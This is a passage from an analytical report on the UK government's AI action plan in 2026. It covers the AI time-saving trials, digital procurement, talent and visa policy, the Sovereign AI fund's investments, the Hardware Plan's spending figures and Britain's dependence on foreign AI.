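By May 2026 DSIT was calling the replacement of outdated systems "our most urgent task". In October the government promised an action plan by the end of the year for setting up a taskforce on the problem, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). That was little progress almost two years after Clifford's report. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had already criticised the government's digital roadmap for repeating earlier strategies and lacking an adequate plan for delivery.

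The state also lacks skilled buyers, which makes it hard to be a great customer. In its January 2025 report, the NAO counted 15 people in the Government Commercial Function who focused on the 19 strategic digital suppliers. Another 120 people with a digital focus worked at the Crown Commercial Service, whose framework contracts were used for £9 billion of digital purchases in 2022-23.

The auditors' most encouraging recent findings concern the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to around 23 million people. The NAO's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, examined six cases and found valuable experiments, including AI that helps to keep child maintenance payments flowing. It reported "indications of positive impact" on service and productivity. But it also found that DWP applied good practice unevenly and had more to do to share what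 its staff learned, which shows that Clifford's silos can exist inside a single department.

### How much time does AI save?

Two government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook, reached different conclusions in 2025. In the larger trial, GDS gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for the last three months of 2024, and users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade tested 1,000 licences over the same months. Its evaluators found that staff liked Copilot and saved time on writing and summarising, but found no robust evidence that the savings made the department more productive. In the tasks they observed, people who used Copilot to analyse data in Excel were slower and less accurate than people who did not.

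The two findings can both be true. GDS reported users' own estimates of minutes saved, while the business department also looked for a change in what staff got done, though it collected limited data on this. Someone who writes emails faster may send more of them, which colleagues then have to read. AI assistants have improved a great deal since 2024, so neither trial is a good guide to what today's tools can do, but the difference between time saved and work done still matters.

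Clifford's evidence for time savings was weaker than either trial. He wrote that AI assistants could free up to 20% of an employee's time and that AI could cut the time to produce final documents by 20% to 80%. His footnotes for both claims read only "Business leader interviews, August 2024", with no names, number of interviews or method. The 26 minutes a day that civil servants reported saving is about 6% of a working day. He had firmer evidence for a marking tool. A published technical report found the tool 92% accurate in a pilot with teachers, but the pilot covered only year 4 literacy.

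Clifford's largest figure was the £400 billion that AI adoption could add to the British economy by 2030, roughly a seventh of the economy's size in 2024. It came from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a study by the consultancy Public First. Google sells AI, which doesn't make the estimate wrong, but the government should not have based much on it without an independent check. Clifford didn't need the figure, because most of his recommendations on adoption would make sense for a far smaller gain.

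The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed the government's supposed £45 billion annual saving from digitisation under "hype" and warned that such claims encourage people to think over-optimism will be rewarded. In its October reply, the government said that its financial systems did not allow it to publish yearly figures for spending on digital transformation, which are needed to work out the net saving.

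### Accuracy, accountability, jobs and suppliers

Some critics doubt that AI gives reliable answers about public services. The Open Data Institute reports in *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver* that ChatGPT and Gemini often get such questions wrong, partly because officials publish data in formats that AI tools can't use well. The government can fix some of this by publishing better data. Its own tools can also draw on official sources, and staff can check the results. The government should subtract the time spent checking from any saving it reports.

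A correct system can still be hard to challenge. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), MPs and peers warned that people often don't know AI is affecting them and that nobody can see why a system produced its result. They also objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which may include councils with few technical staff. Murray's May letter partly addresses these concerns, as ministers are continuing the mandatory rollout of a standard for recording the algorithms that public bodies use. A public record helps people find out that a tool exists, but anyone it has treated unfairly also needs a way to get the decision changed.

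Starmer wrote in the DSIT response that AI gives frontline staff "the precious gift of time". Staff may reasonably worry that the Treasury will turn the time saved into job cuts. The usual reply is that demand is growing, as it is at DWP, so the same staff can help more people. That is plausible, but ministers can't then count the same time as a saving on wages. If probation officers spend the time they save with offenders, the service improves but the wage bill doesn't fall.

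The plan could also make the state more dependent on a few large companies. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee named Palantir, an American data company, as the most worrying case, alongside Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The committee wants the government to use a 2027 break clause to leave Palantir's contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform.

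The argument for buying from such companies is that they often have the best products, and that in-house tools can become outdated within a year or so, as Redbox did. Clifford's recommendations on open code and compatible systems would make it easier to change supplier later. But the government has committed to open code only "whenever appropriate", and its commercial strategy favours buying. In October it agreed to write a strategy to reduce dependence on single suppliers, with more open standards and stronger in-house teams, but it would neither promise nor rule out using the Palantir break clause.

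## How did the plan aim to bring AI talent and frontier companies to Britain, and what has been done?

Clifford wanted to train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030 (recommendations 14 to 19) and raise Britain's share of the world's top 1,000 AI researchers (recommendations 20 to 22), where ten people make up one percentage point. Training depends on universities and employers, while attracting elite researchers depends on money, visas and personal recruitment. Clifford also wanted Britain to have frontier companies of its own, so recommendation 50 proposed the state unit now called Sovereign AI.

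### Training AI professionals

Recommendation 14 was to measure the skills gap, because the last government-funded survey of the AI labour market dated from 2020. Clifford therefore set his training target before anyone knew the size of the gap, and the plan's footnote for the target cites only internal estimates. The plan also recommended more AI degrees designed with employers (recommendation 15), bringing in more women, who held 22% of jobs in AI and data science (16), and more apprenticeships and other non-degree routes (17). It proposed a scholarship as prestigious as the Rhodes, starting with 100 students (18), and retraining for workers whose jobs AI changes (19).

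The government has set up the scholarships. According to DSIT's January 2026 update, the Spärck scholarship pays for hundreds of master's students at nine universities. A separate scheme, TechGrad, was to take up to 350 British undergraduates in 2026 and then support up to 900 students a year.

Ministers talk more about the one million free AI courses that companies had helped to deliver by January, towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030. A short course may help an accountant use a chatbot well, which fits recommendation 19, but it won't train her as a machine-learning engineer. The scholarships might produce engineers, but only a few thousand by 2030. Most of the tens of thousands of extra AI professionals Clifford wanted would have to come through ordinary degrees and apprenticeships. That is possible, since 46,000 students graduated from AI-relevant courses in 2022, but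 DSIT gave no running total of the extra professionals trained.

### Headhunters, visas and fellowships

Recommendation 20 proposed a government headhunting team "on a par with top AI firms". The team would approach a small number of exceptional people, make each a specific offer and help them move to Britain. Clifford thought the benefits could be large "if one individual founds the next DeepMind or OpenAI". Such a success would be rare, so years without one wouldn't prove that the idea was bad, and it would be hard to tell a good team from a poor one.

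DSIT promised only to consider the proposal, but it then hired recruiters from companies such as X and Google DeepMind. They helped the AI Security Institute grow to over 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. In January 2026 the government also doubled the resources of its Global Talent Taskforce, which helps people move to Britain and companies open offices there. The institute's growth is a success, but in its update DSIT names no founder whom the recruiters persuaded to start a company in Britain.

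Recommendation 21 was about visas. The High Potential Individual visa lets recent graduates of listed foreign universities come to Britain without a job offer. Clifford pointed out that the list excluded the Indian Institutes of Technology and, since 2020, Carnegie Mellon in the United States, although both produce some of the world's best AI graduates. The list is based on general university rankings, so it can leave out a university that is outstanding at computer science.

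The existing routes in DSIT's response include the Skilled Worker and Global Talent visas. But a Skilled Worker needs an employer as a sponsor, and a new graduate may not have the record that Global Talent requires. The High Potential Individual visa lets someone arrive first and then look for work or a co-founder.

The government has since expanded that visa, along with the Global Talent and Innovator Founder routes. But neither the response nor the January update says that Carnegie Mellon or the Indian institutes were added to the list, so the longer list may not include them.

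Clifford also asked the government to look at the cost of visas. When his plan came out, an adult migrant paid a health surcharge of £1,035 a year, usually up front, so a five-year visa cost over £5,000 before the application fee. The government now refunds visa fees for some researchers. Companies that work with Sovereign AI get visa decisions within one working day and up to ten free visas for research staff, according to *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall, 2026). Start-ups outside the scheme still have to pay.

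The expanded routes were also exceptions to a policy of reducing immigration. The government promised them in a 2025 white paper that raised the skill threshold for the Skilled Worker visa to degree level and proposed doubling the usual wait for permanent settlement from five years to ten. The higher threshold hardly affects AI researchers, who nearly all have degrees, but the longer wait could matter a good deal to someone with a family who is choosing between London and Toronto.

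Recommendation 22 was for 40 Turing AI Fellowships. Fifteen would go to specialists in other subjects who wanted to learn AI in depth, and 25 would replace existing fellows as their terms ended. DSIT agreed to expand the programme by 2026/27, but its January update did not mention it. The update instead reported that Sovereign AI had expanded the Encode Fellowship, a different scheme run by ARIA and the investment firm Pillar VC.

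An elite researcher who moves to London may well join Google DeepMind, or the local office of OpenAI or Anthropic. That would raise Britain's share of top researchers without giving it a frontier company of its own.

### The case for a national champion

Clifford wrote that developers had trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and he expected similar growth by 2029. He argued that the leading companies were so far ahead that private investors alone would not fund a new challenger, especially in the next two to three years. He concluded that the state would have to take "a more activist approach", like that of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s.

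MITI steered loans and foreign technology to Japanese manufacturers and protected them from competitors. Singapore's board mostly attracted foreign multinationals, with land, tax breaks and trained workers. Clifford did not choose between these two models, and so left open whether a champion had to be British-owned.

Both agencies were also helping their countries catch up in industries that others had already mastered, such as steel and electronics. Choosing winners is harder when nobody knows what the technology will look like in five years. Even in the easier case, MITI made mistakes, such as trying to keep Honda out of car-making.

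A more basic problem is that if a challenger is too expensive and risky for private investors, it is not obvious why a government short of money should pay for it. Clifford's best answer is that the state can offer more than money, such as data, sites with power, visas and government contracts. In exchange, Sovereign AI was meant to secure Britain a share of the profits and influence over how frontier AI is governed.

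### How investment came back

Clifford listed five things the unit should offer, starting with direct investment. DSIT's response in January 2025 included versions of the other four, but not direct investment. The table compares these lists with what companies could get by December 2026, according to the fund's website, Kendall's launch speech and government announcements.

| Clifford's offer | Government response, January 2025 | By December 2026 |
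|---|---|---|
| Direct investment and joint ventures | Not listed | £500 million fund, with £60 million more announced |
| Sites for computing and access to it abroad | AI Growth Zones and strategic use of new computers | Up to 1 million GPU hours per start-up |
| Valuable public data and research | "Exploring" access to data | £8 million for OpenBind and an offer of curated national datasets |
| Help to recruit talent and founders | Help for top talent to relocate | One-day visa decisions and up to ten free visas |
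| Work with the national security community | Help to build relationships | Joint investment in a defence company |

DSIT did not intend its list to be complete. Later in 2025, a minister told MPs that the unit, by then backed by £500 million, would "combine equity investment with other levers" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*).

DSIT's list of the unit's first-year achievements did not include buying shares. Besides the fellowship, the unit gave computing time to researchers, including a Cambridge team that models materials, and put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset of protein structures for AI drug discovery. OpenBind is a good use of public money, because a single company has little reason to pay for data that its rivals can also use.

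Kendall launched the investment fund on 16 April 2026. James Wise, of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, chairs it, and Josephine Kant was its head of ventures at the launch. Kendall said that an investment committee would choose companies without political interference. This should protect the fund from ministers' pet projects, but it is very different from the approach of MITI, the Japanese ministry that directed whole industries.

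### What the fund has backed

Sovereign AI advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million on market terms, although the description that its website gives to search engines has an upper limit of £20 million. Government announcements name these four investments:

- **Callosum**, the fund's first investment, builds AI infrastructure.
- **OLIX** designs AI chips. The fund joined a funding round announced in August 2026.
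- **Fractile** also designs AI chips. The fund invested in November, alongside the British Business Bank.
- **Agon** makes autonomous defence systems. The fund invested together with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026).

The fund also had five "right of first refusal" deals by April, which let it invest when a company next raises money. At least one was with a company developing AI agents that keep learning from real-world use.

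None of the four companies above builds frontier models, but others in Britain are trying to. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the start-up Cosine is working on "sovereign frontier models". Foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products run, are one of the fund's five priority sectors. In this sector, the fund is looking for new designs and "compute-efficient approaches that don't require hyperscaler budgets".

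That is realistic, given what the fund can offer. A million GPU hours is equivalent to running a thousand chips for six weeks, which is generous for a start-up testing a new design. But Meta reported using about 31 million GPU hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and frontier models have advanced considerably since then. Unless one of the new designs is far more efficient, the fund can't pay for a British competitor to the leading labs.

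Chips may be a better investment. Clifford wanted champions at "critical layers" of AI technology, which could include hardware, and Britain is good at designing chips. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) argues that the market is moving from general-purpose processors towards specialised ones, and that this gives new companies a chance. But these companies may not have needed the fund. Clifford argued that private investors would not fund them, yet private investors backed both Fractile and OLIX. Fractile announced a £165 million funding round in May, six months before the fund invested, and OLIX's round was worth at least £100 million.

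The government may help more as a customer. On 6 December it announced contracts worth £146.8 million with Fractile, OLIX and a third chip company, Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). The contracts are advance market commitments, in which the buyer promises to purchase a product that is not yet on the market if it meets an agreed specification. The chips will go into the AI Research Resource, where other possible customers can see how well they work. One risk is that the state now owns shares in two of the companies whose chips it has to judge.

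Sovereign AI also has a £100 million procurement scheme, which opened in August with four competitions covering NHS productivity, efficient computing, defence and the security of AI agents. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) explains that small companies can get some payments up front. Winners keep their intellectual property and may sell the results worldwide.

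Critics can fairly object that taxpayers will pay to develop products whose profits or makers may end up abroad. Defenders can reply that a company with only one customer is not a champion, and that few good companies would bid if they had to give up their inventions. If the fund owns shares, the public also gains when a company does well or a foreign buyer takes it over. But a company can win a contract without selling the state shares, in which case the public gets only the product it paid for.

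### Whose champion?

In July 2026 the New Statesman published figures from freedom of information requests showing that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were American-owned (Darling, 2026, *Who owns the future?*). Start-ups often register in the United States because American investors prefer it, so the government, through Sovereign AI, pays the legal fees of those that want to become British companies. That changes where a company is registered and which law governs it, but not necessarily who owns most of the shares.

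Clifford was relaxed about foreign ownership. He counted DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", although Google bought it in 2014. Ministers make a similar claim about Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, although the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of it.

Whether a foreign-owned company can be a champion depends on what Britain wants from it. DeepMind counts as one if the aim is growth, because it provides well-paid jobs, tax revenue and experienced people who may go on to start companies. It mostly doesn't count if Britain wants a share of the profits or a say in how the most powerful models behave, because its owner, Google, gets the profits and makes the final decisions.

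The fund also gives Britain little influence, even over British-owned companies. A £10 million stake in a company that has raised hundreds of millions buys very little control, and Kendall mentioned no conditions on safety or governance in her launch speech. So far Britain has probably gained more influence from the AI Security Institute, which had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026 without owning a stake in the companies that made them.

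### How much of the £1.1 billion is new?

In June 2026 the government published the AI Hardware Plan. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* and others call it the government's sovereignty plan. DSIT puts the plan's total at "over £1.1 billion" of public and private investment. The main items add up to £1,118 million, excluding the Sovereign AI fund.

| Item | Amount | New money? |
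|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer for the AI Research Resource | £750 million | Described as new, but overlaps with an earlier commitment |
| Venture fund for hardware companies | Up to £150 million | New, but conditional |
| Hardware innovation programme | £120 million | Described as new |
| Skills | £80 million | £45 million |
| Hardware security research | £18 million | Described as new |

The supercomputer makes the biggest difference. The government had already committed over £1 billion to the AI Research Resource in its 2025 Spending Review, and it has not explained how much of the £750 million comes on top of that. Part of the money is for the advance market commitment on chips, which ministers raised to £150 million, but they had already promised up to £100 million of that by December 2025 (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). A second supercomputer, in Edinburgh, has a £750 million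 budget. RCR Wireless counted it as part of the plan, but the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* lists it as additional.

The British Business Bank is providing the venture fund's money as an investment it hopes to recover. In June the deal still depended on due diligence and legal negotiations. Excluding the bank's investment and the supercomputer, the clearly new money comes to about £183 million, which is useful for a small industry but about a sixth of the headline figure.

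### Dependence on foreign AI

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies, and called for a sovereign AI strategy. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, warned that without urgent action the country could become a "high-value AI customer", according to Daws's *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (2026). A year earlier, Cambridge researchers had similarly concluded in ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) that the government's approach could "not yet" preserve Britain's ability to make its own choices.

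Some in the industry think the main problem is money. In a letter that ITPro reported on 30 September 2026, they asked for £20 billion, forty times the fund's original size. The fund argues, in Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), that Britain should concentrate on areas where it can win and not try to outspend larger economies. The Chancellor, John Healey, has moved slightly towards the critics with the extra £60 million for the fund announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

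More money would not remove every kind of dependence. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that a business can gain "operational sovereignty" by using open models on secure local computers and making it easy to switch suppliers. He said it still lacks "strategic sovereignty" if the most capable models belong to companies abroad. The Hardware Plan helps much more with operational sovereignty than with strategic sovereignty.

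For the second, Britain needs either its own frontier developer or reliable access to other countries' models. The Council's advice, sent to ministers in July and published in October, includes securing trusted access to leading models and investing in skills and data, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). British chips might help secure that access, since a country is harder to cut off if the leading labs need its products. But DSIT acknowledges that only a few places can manufacture the most advanced chips, so a British design may still depend on a factory overseas.
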